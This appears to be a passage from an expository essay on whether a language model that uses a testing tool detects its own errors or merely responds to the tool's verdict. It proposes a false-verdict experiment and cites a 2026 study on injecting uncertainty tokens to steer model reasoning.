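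Whether the network detected the error by itself depends on what the tool sends back. If the tool sends only "test failed", the comparison happened outside the network, and the network is responding to the verdict. If the tool sends only the number 2, the network has to compare it with 3, either in its activity or in the working it writes. The network then detects the mismatch itself, using input from the tool as a person uses input from their eyes.

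Researchers could test this by sending a false verdict. Suppose the program returns 3, as expected, but the message reads "test failed, got 3". A model that rewrites the program is responding to the verdict, while one that points out that 3 was the expected result has compared the actual and expected results itself.

Some evidence suggests that models can respond to a warning more easily than they can produce one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four open models failed to correct their reasoning mainly because they didn't notice their errors. Inserting an outside signal of uncertainty into their reasoning steered them away from mistaken paths. But even when the models were told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

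The network and the testing tool in the rounding example have a better claim to be a single system than a student and a teacher do, because the network produced the expected value itself, whereas a teacher brings a separate standard. The comparison with a teacher would be much closer if the user had written the test. The test could then fail because the program didn't match the user's expectation, even though the network had correctly predicted that the program would return 2.
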